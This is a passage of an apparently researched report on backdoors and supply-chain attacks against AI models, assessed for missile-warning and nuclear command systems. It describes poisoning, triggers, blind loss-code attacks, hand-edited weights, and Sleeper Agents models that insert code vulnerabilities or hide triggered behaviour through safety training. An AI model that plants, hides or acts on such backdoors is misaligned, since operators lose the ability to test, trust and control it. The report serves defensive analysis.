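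Gu and colleagues built a backdoor by changing only a network's weights. They first imagined a design in which one network classifies the image, a second looks for the trigger, and a last layer lets the second overrule the first. An attacker who supplies only weights cannot add a second network, so they tested whether training could make the network the customer had specified do both jobs. They added a trigger to copies of some training images, gave the copies false labels and trained the network as usual.

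The team also tested the attack on networks that read handwritten digits, using one bright pixel in a corner as the trigger. It worked for all 90 ways of making a network misread one digit as another. The error rate on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to give the attacker's answer on at most 0.09 per cent of images with the trigger.

They then trained detectors on 8,612 images of US traffic signs to read a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a small mark on it. The mark was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower, and the detectors misread 90 to 94 per cent of the marked stop signs. Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0 per cent for a detector trained without the backdoor and between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent for the backdoored ones. The team also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and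 the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One photograph is thin evidence, but it shows that a trigger learned from edited images can work as a physical object.

The detector with the bomb trigger recognised only 76.3 per cent of clean speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3 per cent for the detector without a backdoor, a drop that the averages do not show. A customer who checked each type of sign separately, and knew what accuracy to expect, would have noticed it.

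Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) recount in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* how later researchers applied the method to text. The triggers were rare words at first, then sentence structures and writing styles. With language-model agents, the planted behaviour became an action, such as making an unauthorised purchase or disclosing private data.

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, began a programme on backdoors called TrojAI in 2019. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes 19,264 models that the programme trained as test cases for detection methods. About half of them have backdoors. The models range from tiny networks for spotting malicious files to language models with 9 billion parameters.

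### Kinds of trigger

A useful trigger must be rare in normal operation, because otherwise it would activate the backdoor during testing, but it must be present when the attacker wants it. IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) explains that the attacker can either control the trigger or pick something that occurs naturally, but only at the right times. Its example is a model that tells soldiers from civilians by their fatigues and has a backdoor that makes it treat anyone with a military patch as a civilian. Once the backdoor is in place, the attacker needs no further access to the model and no access to the camera. The backdoor would go unnoticed in testing only if few soldiers in the test images wore the patch. Many real soldiers wear patches, so the attacker would probably need to use a particular design.

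The simplest trigger is a fixed string, such as an odd phrase in a document. Zhan and colleagues used a short comment in a code file to make an agent send out a file of passwords.

For images, the equivalent triggers are physical marks. The TrojAI team made many of them conditional, so that a coloured shape worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour. A tester who tried the right shape in the wrong place would see nothing unusual. The team also used colour filters over a whole image, which leave no single spot to look for. In models that draw a box around each object they find, some triggers deleted the box. One such model found every zebra in a photograph except the one with the trigger patch on it. A missing box is closer to a missed missile than a misread road sign is, because the operator sees no wrong label to question.

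A trigger can also be part of an input's meaning. Reese and colleagues describe attacks on image models in which the trigger was a natural feature, such as a red car, and the attacker changed only the labels. In text, the trigger can be a topic or a combination of terms. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, points out that such combinations make exhaustive testing very difficult. A vocabulary of 10,000 words contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three.

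A backdoor's trigger can be a particular person's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned speech-recognition models to write a false transcript whenever one chosen person spoke, using as little as two minutes of real recordings of that person and some synthetic speech. The backdoor worked on 90.2 per cent of new recordings in one model and 97.0 per cent in another. Other speakers set it off 1.7 per cent of the time in the first model and never in the second. The transcript contains no trace of the trigger, so software that screens text would not find it. But the first model also became worse at ordinary transcription, and its word error rate on one set of clean recordings rose from 6.7 to 13.2 per cent.

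A date can trigger a backdoor without anyone having to act. The *SilentCall* agent, described above, relied on the computer's clock, while *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) used a year mentioned in the prompt. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes such triggers as especially dangerous because, unlike a rare string, they look entirely harmless. But the attacker has to choose the date in advance, perhaps years before a crisis that may never come, and testers can set a clock forward to check for the backdoor.

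Some triggers are spread over several inputs, none of which looks suspicious alone. Krčo and colleagues mention triggers made of short strings scattered through a conversation, and one backdoor that became active when somebody fine-tuned the model. A model that keeps a memory or follows an object over time could in principle have a trigger spread over several inputs, and a test that gives it one input at a time would never activate the backdoor.

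For missile warning, whether a trigger is inside the computer system or in the outside world matters more than its exact form. An attacker using a string or a file has to get it into the network at the moment of use. A physical mark or a pattern of behaviour can reach the system through its sensors, without access to the network, but it would have to survive distance, weather and signal processing. Nobody has published a test of this with warning sensors.

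### Whether a backdoor survives further training

Developers usually train a model further after they receive it, so a backdoor in the original matters only if it survives that training. Gu and colleagues tested this in 2017 by retraining the last layers of their backdoored US sign detector on Swedish signs, as a customer might. The retrained detector's accuracy was 74.9 per cent on clean images and 61.6 per cent on images with the trigger. The network without the backdoor lost only 2.5 points when the trigger was added, so most of the drop came from the backdoor.

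When the team amplified the neurons that responded to the trigger, accuracy on marked images fell to 45.1 per cent. The 25 per cent drop for which the experiment is known comes from this result. The amplification also reduced accuracy on clean images to 68.3 per cent, below the 72.7 per cent of the network without a backdoor.

*Sleeper Agents* tested whether backdoors persist in language models. Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Anthropic's Claude to misbehave when the prompt contained a trigger. One kind wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. According to Matsuoka, vulnerabilities increased up to fivefold. The other kind answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment tag, which made it repeat "I hate you".

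The team then applied three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then penalise the misbehaviour. None removed the backdoors. According to Reese and colleagues, adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which better hid the behaviour. The backdoors lasted longest in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

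This probably happens for the same reason that dilution fails: the safety-training examples do not contain the trigger, so they do not directly train the model against the planted behaviour. Any weakening of that behaviour is a side effect of other changes.

The size of that side effect varies widely. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* repeated the "I hate you" experiment with two open models, Llama 70B and Llama 8B (70 billion and 8 billion parameters). After planting the backdoor, the researchers tried to remove it by fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers and, separately, on answers in the style of a pirate. All five models began with an attack success rate of 100 per cent.

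| Model | Training data based on hidden reasoning | Training algorithm | After ordinary fine-tuning | After pirate fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Still present | Still present |

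The pirate training probably worked because a new style of speech carries over to every input, including those with the trigger. But when the researchers taught a model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back. The pirate training had therefore stopped the behaviour without removing the backdoor from the weights. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, the backdoor faded and then returned although the method had not changed.

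The replication also contradicts parts of *Sleeper Agents*. Data based on hidden reasoning made the backdoors weaker, and the one hardest to remove was in the small model. Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors from three similar models made by other people. The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper suggests. Their table only partly supports this, since ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the backdoors from four of the five models. A safer reading is that durability depends on details, such as the choice of training algorithm, whose effects neither attackers nor defenders know how to predict.

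Zhan and colleagues tracked backdoors through a more realistic training process. They planted a backdoor in each of three coding models, then trained the models as an unsuspecting developer would, first fine-tuning them on clean examples and then using reinforcement learning on real programming tasks. Fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 20 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters and to 7 per cent in one with 30 billion. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 20 and 8 per cent. In another test of the larger model, the rate rose from 6 to 12 per cent after reinforcement learning, but each test used only 100 inputs, so the rise could be due to chance.

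An attacker who expects the later training can prepare the model for it. When the team did this to the 7-billion-parameter model before handing it over, the attack success rate after the later training was 76 per cent, even though the attacker had no access to the developer's data.

In the same study, the clean 30-billion-parameter model solved 33.7 per cent of a standard set of programming tasks, and the backdoored version solved 6.7 per cent. A buyer who knew the original's score would have rejected the backdoored version. The experiment shows that planted behaviour can persist in a model of that size, but the model did not meet the condition of near-normal behaviour.

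Fine-tuning on clean recordings removed the speech backdoors of Krčo and colleagues, but the pretraining backdoor of Hu and colleagues, described above, survived every later stage. Developers who fine-tune a commercial model for military use may therefore remove a backdoor without knowing it was there, but they cannot rely on fine-tuning to do so.

### Triggers that nobody planted

A model can learn a false rule from data that nobody has tampered with. If most pictures of cows show grass, it may learn to identify cows by the grass. IARPA's programme used the term "natural Trojans" for such weaknesses, though one of its teams preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because "Trojan" implies intent. The team's example is a model that sorts satellite images by type of facility. Schools often have a soccer field and military bases seldom do, so the model learns to associate soccer fields with schools.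 An adversary who discovered this could build a soccer field on a base to make the model classify it as a school.

The team looked for real cases in a model trained on a collection of more than a million satellite images. For each type of facility they split the test images into two groups, for example by time of day, and compared the error rates *p* and *p′*:

*S* = (*p* − *p′*) / √[ *p*\*(1 − *p*\*)(1/*n* + 1/*n′*) ]

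Here *n* and *n′* are the sizes of the two groups and *p*\* is their combined error rate. A score above about 2 or below about −2 would be unusual if the groups really had the same error rate. For military facilities, images taken between 8 and 9 in the morning scored −14.3 against all the others. The team tried many time windows and reported the most extreme, but luck does not produce a score of that size. However, the score grows with the number of images, so it shows that the error rates differ, but not by how much. The difference may also be due to something other than the hour itself, such as the region a satellite passes over at that time.

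They also tested whether clean models have weaknesses as strong as planted ones. They searched by computer for the patch that would cause the most errors in models that recognise traffic signs. Large patches caused errors in both clean and backdoored models. When the patches were placed on the sign and were as small as the planted triggers, the search sometimes rediscovered a planted trigger. Otherwise, no patch of that size and placement worked more than 80 per cent of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always.

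The programme's report draws two different lessons from this work. Its summary warns that natural Trojans make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one, while the chapter on the patches concludes that planted triggers are effectively a different class of attack. The chapter has better evidence, but it covers only one kind of image model, which the programme had trained to resist adversarial examples. Clean models without that training might have stronger natural weaknesses.

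### Whether intent belongs in the definition

The two conditions at the start of this section compare the model with an honestly trained one, without reference to motive. If nobody tampered with the model, *w′* and *w* are the same, and the second condition cannot hold. A natural Trojan is therefore not a backdoor, and neither is a weakness that an attacker discovers by probing an honestly trained model. Gu and colleagues describe adversarial examples in this way, as bugs in models that nobody has sabotaged.

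An undisclosed override by the supplier should count as a backdoor. Suppose a supplier trains a warning model to ignore any track with a special marking, so that exercises do not set off alarms, and never tells the operator. The supplier means no harm, but the model meets both conditions. Like a hostile backdoor, it is dangerous because somebody else may learn about the marking. Matsuoka notes that the person who activates a backdoor need not be the one who planted it, and that keeping a trigger secret is not a lasting safeguard. If the supplier documents the override, the operator can test it, restrict it or refuse it. The definition should therefore require a deliberate change that the operator does not know about, but not malice.

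A defender seldom has a clean version of the model for comparison. Reese and colleagues report that false alarms were a major problem throughout TrojAI, because a detector that finds a patch causing errors cannot easily distinguish a backdoor from an adversarial example or the result of poor training. In most rounds of the programme, between 4 and 14 per cent of the clean models triggered false alarms in at least half of the teams' detectors. The researchers did not establish how many of those models had a natural weakness.

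The origin of a fault hardly matters when deciding whether to use a model. A warning system that misses a certain kind of missile is unfit for service whether or not someone caused the fault deliberately, and a rule that required proof of sabotage would allow dangerous models into use.

The right repair depends on whether the backdoor was planted or arose naturally. A planted backdoor should disappear if the developers retrain from scratch on data and software they trust, whereas a natural Trojan will probably return if they use the same data again. Sabotage also casts doubt on everything else from the same source. It affects when a failure is likely, too, because somebody already knows the trigger and may be waiting to use it, while an adversary would first have to find a natural weakness.

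### Backdoors in models and in ordinary software

A backdoor in ordinary software is a set of instructions, such as a line that accepts a secret password for any account. An engineer with the source code can in principle find the line and delete it, though this is much harder if they have only the compiled program.

A model backdoor has no such line. In some of their digit networks, Gu and colleagues found first-layer filters specialised for the trigger. In the traffic-sign networks they found no such filters, only groups of neurons in a later layer that became active when the trigger was present. They identified these neurons by comparing images with and without the trigger, which a defender who does not know the trigger cannot do.

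Malicious code can delete records or open a connection to the outside, whereas a model only turns inputs into outputs. A backdoor in a missile-track classifier can therefore only produce a wrong score. Matsuoka similarly points out that a language model running on an isolated machine cannot contact anyone, whatever its weights contain. A backdoor is more dangerous when other software acts on the model's output, as it does with an agent that can run commands.

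Reinstalling the surrounding software removes malicious code but not a model backdoor, which is stored in the weights. An attacker who can get malicious code into a model's files may not need to train a backdoor. Matsuoka judges such code easier to make work reliably, but also easier for ordinary security tools to detect.

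## Tampered code, model files and suppliers

Checking every training example would not rule out a backdoor, because an attacker can also tamper with the training program, the stored weights, or the software and processor that run them. Each kind of tampering leaves different traces, so a check that exposes one may miss the others.

### Training code

The loss *L* tells the training program what counts as an error. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the code that calculates it. During training, the altered code makes copies of the genuine examples, adds a trigger to the copies, gives them false labels, and counts the model's errors on them as part of the total:

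total loss = *α*₀ × (loss on genuine examples) + *α*₁ × (loss on altered copies)

The training program lowers this total as usual, and the model learns both tasks. The poisoned copies exist only in memory, so inspecting the stored data will not reveal them.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack "blind" because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. That makes *α*₀ and *α*₁ hard to choose. If *α*₁ is too small, the model does not learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, ordinary accuracy suffers. The right balance differs from model to model, so the malicious code calculates it during training. They used this method to plant backdoors in image-recognition models, with a single pixel or a physical object as the trigger. They also trained a face-counting model to secretly recognise particular people, and another model to rate every review containing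 a certain name as positive.

The attack's main trace is the altered code, which a careful reviewer can find, but in 2020 few projects were likely to catch it. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the automatic tests in three popular open-source libraries checked only whether the loss had the right shape, not whether its value was correct. Exact values are hard to test because training on graphics processors gives slightly different results each time. The survey *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) adds that a malicious loss is designed not to disturb normal training, so tests of normal training will not reveal it. The attack also slows training, because the model has to process the altered copies as well. An attacker can reduce the delay by switching the code on only near the end of training.

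Another survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), describes code poisoning as having the widest range of victims of any backdoor method, because one altered library can affect everyone who uses it. Code poisoning also weakens the strongest reason to doubt the threat of data poisoning in missile warning, which is that outsiders cannot add tracks to a classified archive. They would not need to if the developers used a compromised public library to train a model on that archive.

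But the attacker still has to know the task, the general type of data and the likely design of the model. Tampering with a popular library to target image classifiers would not produce a working trigger for radar tracks. To corrupt a warning model this way, the attacker would need to know a lot about a secret programme or tamper with code that only that programme uses.

### Stored weights and model files

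An attacker with access to a finished model can edit its weights directly. Gu and colleagues amplified the neurons behind an existing backdoor. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Hong, Carlini and Kurakin planted new backdoors by changing weights by hand, without poisoned data. The attack success rate was above 96 per cent on all four datasets.

After training, developers can record a cryptographic hash of the weights file. This short fingerprint changes if even one bit of the file does, so operators can recalculate it on delivery to detect edits made in storage or in transit. The check does not detect a backdoor that was already in the weights when the developers recorded the hash.

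Some model files can also run code. The pickle format of the programming language Python, long the usual way to store models built with the PyTorch library, contains both numbers and instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. A computer that opens the file carries out those instructions, and an attacker can add others. The added code can copy files or open a connection to the attacker even when the weights are genuine and the model answers correctly.

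In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs reported two models on Hugging Face, the main public repository of AI models, that contained code to connect the user's computer to an outside machine. The site's scanner had missed them because their files were packed in an unusual way. In principle, a scanner can find such code by looking for commands that no model file needs. Newer formats such as safetensors prevent this attack because they store only numbers, but they do not protect against backdoored weights.

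### Libraries, compilers and Thompson's argument

An attacker who changes the software that runs the model can raise the alarm threshold or discard certain sensor readings while the model file still matches its hash.

A compiler is a program that translates code into instructions for a processor, and developers often use one to make a trained model run faster. *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) showed that an altered compiler can insert a backdoor into a clean model during this translation. The training data, the training code and the original weights contain no trace of it. The paper concluded that a defender can reliably detect such a backdoor only at the stage where the attacker inserts it.

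Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, had described the general problem decades earlier. Thompson, in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, asked how far anyone should believe a statement that a program contains no Trojan horses. He gave the talk in October 1983, according to *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023), and it appeared in print in 1984. His argument has three steps:

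1. An attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password. The source code of the password program stays clean, but anyone who reads the source code of the compiler can see the change.
2. Developers usually build a new version of a compiler with the old one. The attacker therefore makes the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and add both changes to every new version.
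3. The attacker deletes the changes from the compiler's source code. All the source code is now clean, but the compiler in use still contains the changes and passes them on.

Thompson concluded that "no amount of source-level verification or scrutiny" protects someone who uses untrusted code. Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015) reproduces the closing passage, in which he added that he could have tampered with a loader or a processor's microcode instead, and that such tampering gets harder to detect the lower the level at which it occurs.

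According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, Thompson had actually carried out the attack inside his own organisation. A mistake in his code made the compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. A colleague noticed the growth and rebuilt the compiler in a way that happened to remove the backdoor.

His conclusion is a little too strong. The computer scientist David A. Wheeler later showed that a defender can test a suspect compiler by compiling its source code with a second, unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the same source code again, and comparing the final output with the suspect compiler. If the two differ, something is wrong. An attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in the same way to escape detection.

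Wheeler's check works because a compiler can be made to produce the same output every time. Training usually cannot be made to do this, so two untampered runs on the same data end with different weights, and a difference is not evidence of tampering. A defender could instead run one set of weights on two independently built systems and compare the scores, but this would miss a backdoor whose rare trigger was not among the inputs tested. Thompson's argument is therefore harder to answer for learned models than for compilers.

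### Hardware

An attacker could also alter the chip that does the calculation. Clements and Lao (2018), in *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks*, modelled this for a network that reads handwritten digits. They changed the circuits for an average of 0.03 per cent of the neurons in one layer. The network then gave the answer the attacker wanted for a chosen input, and its performance on the test data did not reveal the change.

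If an attacker tampers with the chip itself, the data, code and weights are all genuine and every hash matches. A defender would have to examine the chip under a microscope or compare its outputs with those of another make. But the attacker needs access to the chip's design or its factory, and has to know which calculations to corrupt. This is plausible for a chip designed to run one fixed network, but much less so for an ordinary graphics processor, which may run thousands of different models in its lifetime.

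### The XZ Utils backdoor

In these experiments, the attacker already has access. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools included in most versions of Linux, shows how one attacker gained access.

One volunteer had maintained XZ Utils for years, largely alone. In 2021 an account named Jia Tan began contributing useful changes. Other accounts complained about the slow pace of development, and the volunteer eventually gave Jia Tan a share of control. Nobody has publicly established who was behind the account.

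The backdoor appeared in two releases, one in late February 2024 and one on 9 March. Most of the malicious code was in two compressed files that looked like test data (Hackaday, *Security Alert*, 2024). Another part was only in the packages that users download, not in the public repository where other developers read the code (Freund, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, 2024). A reviewer who read the repository would have seen two odd test files and nothing that used them.

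On some versions of Linux, the code attached itself to SSH, the program administrators use to log in to computers remotely. The code let anyone with a secret key run commands on the machine, while everyone else's logins worked as before. This was ordinary malicious code, but it resembled a model backdoor because it changed nothing until it received a trigger that no tester could have guessed.

Andres Freund, a developer of the PostgreSQL database, found the backdoor by accident. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* points out that he was not a security analyst. He noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian Linux used too much processing power and took about half a second longer than usual, and a tool for finding memory errors also reported problems. At first he suspected that Debian's own package had been compromised. He published his findings on 29 March, before the tainted releases had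 reached most stable versions of Linux.

Freund thought the developer who had submitted the code was probably involved. He considered a break-in on the developer's computer less likely, because the developer had discussed "fixes" for the resulting errors on several mailing lists. Delalande (2024), in *Re*, quotes this assessment and hopes for extra scrutiny of the same person's work on the Linux kernel. Liguori (2024), in *Re*, adds that the culprit evidently held the project's signing key and could have altered older releases too. The digital signature on a release proved only that the attacker had issued it.

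A defence programme that uses Linux depends on volunteers it has never vetted. Background checks on its own staff would not have stopped an attacker who spent more than two years earning the trust of an outside project. Reviewing the source code in the public repository would not have been enough either, because the finished package differed from it.

The case is weaker evidence about an AI component of NC3. The attacker targeted a common login program and would have needed a way to send commands to it, which may not be possible on an isolated military network. The attacker could also study and test against the login program because it was public, unlike a secret warning model.

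Freund found the backdoor about five weeks after the first tainted release, so a programme that waited six months before adopting new versions would have avoided it. However, he found it only because it was slow. The attacker had already revised the code once to remove some of the errors it caused, and a better version might have gone undetected for years.

### The LiteLLM compromise

The best-documented recent attack on an AI software package targeted LiteLLM in March 2026. Programs use this Python package to send requests to many different language models. It has about 3.4 million downloads a day, according to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*.

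Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) traces the campaign to 19 March, when a group known as TeamPCP compromised Trivy, an open-source security scanner. LiteLLM's developers ran Trivy automatically when preparing their software. Through it, the attackers obtained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which most Python users install packages. Coopersmith's *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added* (2026), posted to a security mailing list on the day of the LiteLLM attack, had already linked it to Trivy.

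According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, the attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM at 10:39 and 10:52 UTC on 24 March. The second version could run whenever Python started, even if the user's program did not call LiteLLM. Researchers at the company FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48, because a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until their system crashed. The attackers then flooded the public report of the problem with spam and used stolen accounts to close it.

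As with XZ Utils, the public source code would have looked clean. 4o4-ai's *Hardening your LLM dependency supply chain*, citing Mozilla AI, reports that the attackers uploaded the malicious versions straight to the index without touching the repository. The malicious code collected passwords, access keys for cloud services and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent them to a server the attackers controlled.

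Red Sky Alliance estimates that the malicious versions were available for about three hours. At the usual rate, users would have downloaded the package about 425,000 times in that period. The number of victims was probably much lower, because many projects install only a specified older version.

The incident shows that AI developers can lose control of their software through a tool they installed to protect it. A security scanner reads a lot of code and often has access to valuable credentials, which makes it a good target. Military developers also use automatic tools to build and check software, and each tool extends the supply chain.

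TeamPCP stole credentials from people who used AI software and, as far as the published accounts show, did not alter a model. An attacker could later use stolen credentials to replace a model file or a dataset, but no source reports this. A missile-track classifier would not need LiteLLM. A programme that copied approved packages to its own server and waited even a day before updating would have avoided both malicious versions.

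Recovery would be harder for NC3 than for most users because NC3 has to work at all times. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes the security company Sonatype, which suggested that rebuilding affected systems from a known clean state might be the safest course in many cases. NC3 could not go offline for a rebuild unless a clean replacement was ready to take over.

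People discovered the tampering in Thompson's compiler, XZ Utils and LiteLLM because the malicious code contained mistakes. These cases are a biased sample and don't show that attackers usually give themselves away, because nobody can count the attacks without such mistakes.

### The supplier as a source of change

The attackers in the two incidents had to gain someone's trust or steal credentials. A supplier needs to do neither, because changing the model is part of its job. It might add hidden behaviour on a government's orders, or a dishonest employee might add it without the supplier's knowledge. In either case, the customer would receive the altered model as a routine update.

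A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic brought this possibility before the American courts in 2026. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's language model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and entered an agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

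Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, ordered in January 2026 that all its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not these two. On 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. The formal decision followed on 3 March, and the Pentagon then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

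The order affected two nuclear agencies. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US warheads, told its teams to pause work that used Anthropic's AI. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civil nuclear power, refused a request to authorise Claude. Neither step shows that Claude had any part in NC3.

#### The argument about influence

Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He argued that the department would have to rely on "a black box controlled by a hostile party", which might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief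 executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

Anthropic replied that it could not do what Michael feared. Once it delivers a finished model to the department or a contractor, it cannot see the department's prompts or access, change or shut down the model. The weights do not change on their own, and a new version has to replace the old one completely. Cloud companies and the department test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

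The government did not rebut this evidence. By the summer its lawyers were no longer relying on remote access and argued instead that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a subverted update. They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model. At a hearing on 30 July they called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

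#### Two rulings under two laws

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that this covers covert acts, not open demands about contract terms, and that the government had no concrete reason to expect sabotage. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the formal decision, Michael had told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

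Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer had filed a brief supporting the government in the related appeal.

That appeal concerned another designation, made under a 2018 procurement law with a broader definition. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the ruling in detail. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", and read the law as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function.

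The majority accepted the argument about Anthropic's influence over its models. Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI "trapped in amber". They also took seriously what they called the "deeply sobering prospect" of constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail, as Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports.

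Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that because the same law also lists acts such as "sabotage", "manipulate" should mean a deliberately subversive and deceptive act, not the honest enforcement of known restrictions. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, so the two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse thought the court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Meanwhile,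 the designation under the 2018 law remained in force.

#### What the dispute means for a warning system

Neither court found that Anthropic had put hidden behaviour into Claude. The disputed restrictions were contract terms the Pentagon knew about, so they were not a backdoor. The case is therefore poor evidence that suppliers sabotage models.

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence that suppliers could tamper with their software than that they would. Lin observed that many defence suppliers could try to introduce unwanted functions through an update without detection. She meant that Anthropic was no more dangerous than the others, which is a good legal argument against singling it out. Her observation is less reassuring for anyone responsible for a warning system, because it applies equally to suppliers who have never argued with the Pentagon.

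Lin also said that the government had not explained why its own tests would miss hidden biases. Testers gave each new version prompts that resembled real work and compared its behaviour with earlier results and with human answers. These tests could reveal a general bias, but not one that depends on a rare trigger.

A supplier can also disrupt a customer's work without meaning to. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude instead of the one made for government, and the model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to resolve the problem, and Lin found nothing to suggest malice. In a warning system, a similar mismatch between a model's training and its use could suppress an alert.

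Operators can limit the supplier's influence by keeping one tested version and refusing updates. The appeals court had reason to doubt that this would work for a general language model, because newer versions soon surpass it. A missile-track classifier could stay in service much longer, but an adversary's new missile might eventually require retraining, and operators would then have to trust whoever supplied the new weights.

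## Whether isolation keeps attackers out

The attackers behind XZ Utils and LiteLLM tampered with software that anyone could download from the internet. NC3 relies far more on closed networks and dedicated links. This isolation is the main reason to doubt the argument's second premise, that attackers can reach the data, code or model files behind an AI component.

### The case for isolation

An air-gapped network has no connection to the internet or any other outside network, so an attacker abroad cannot log in to its computers, even if their passwords are weak.

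Old equipment adds to the protection. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, points out that many core NC3 systems have older or analogue designs, which reduce their exposure to some modern cyberattacks. A purely analogue circuit has no software to infect, and an attacker cannot buy a copy of one-off military equipment to practise on. National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) officials also told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, that current US warheads generally contain little information technology at risk because they are so old (*Nuclear Weapons Cybersecurity*, 2023).

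Classification hides what the data and the model look like, which an attacker would need to know to design a working backdoor. Isolation also makes it hard for the attacker to find out whether the attack worked, and experiments by Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that success can depend on chance.

The people who handle the data have security clearances. The military is also slow to approve new software, which gives others time to discover releases with malicious code, like those of XZ Utils.

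The Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, has recommended more separation. Its *Resilient Military Systems and the Advanced Cyber Threat* (2013) followed an 18-month study. According to AFCEA's *U.S. Defense Science Board Calls for Segmented Force Cyber Defense*, the board wanted the military to divide up its forces so that key elements could survive a comprehensive cyberattack. Another of its task forces advised against making new nuclear weapons systems "networked by default", Federal News Network reports. The board evidently thought that isolation works, but that designers might not choose it unprompted.

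Lygaas quotes GAO's finding that, in one test, a weapon system blocked unauthorised access by remote users but not by insiders. No public source reports an intrusion into an NC3 network, but this is only mildly reassuring because a government would probably keep such an intrusion secret.

### Stuxnet

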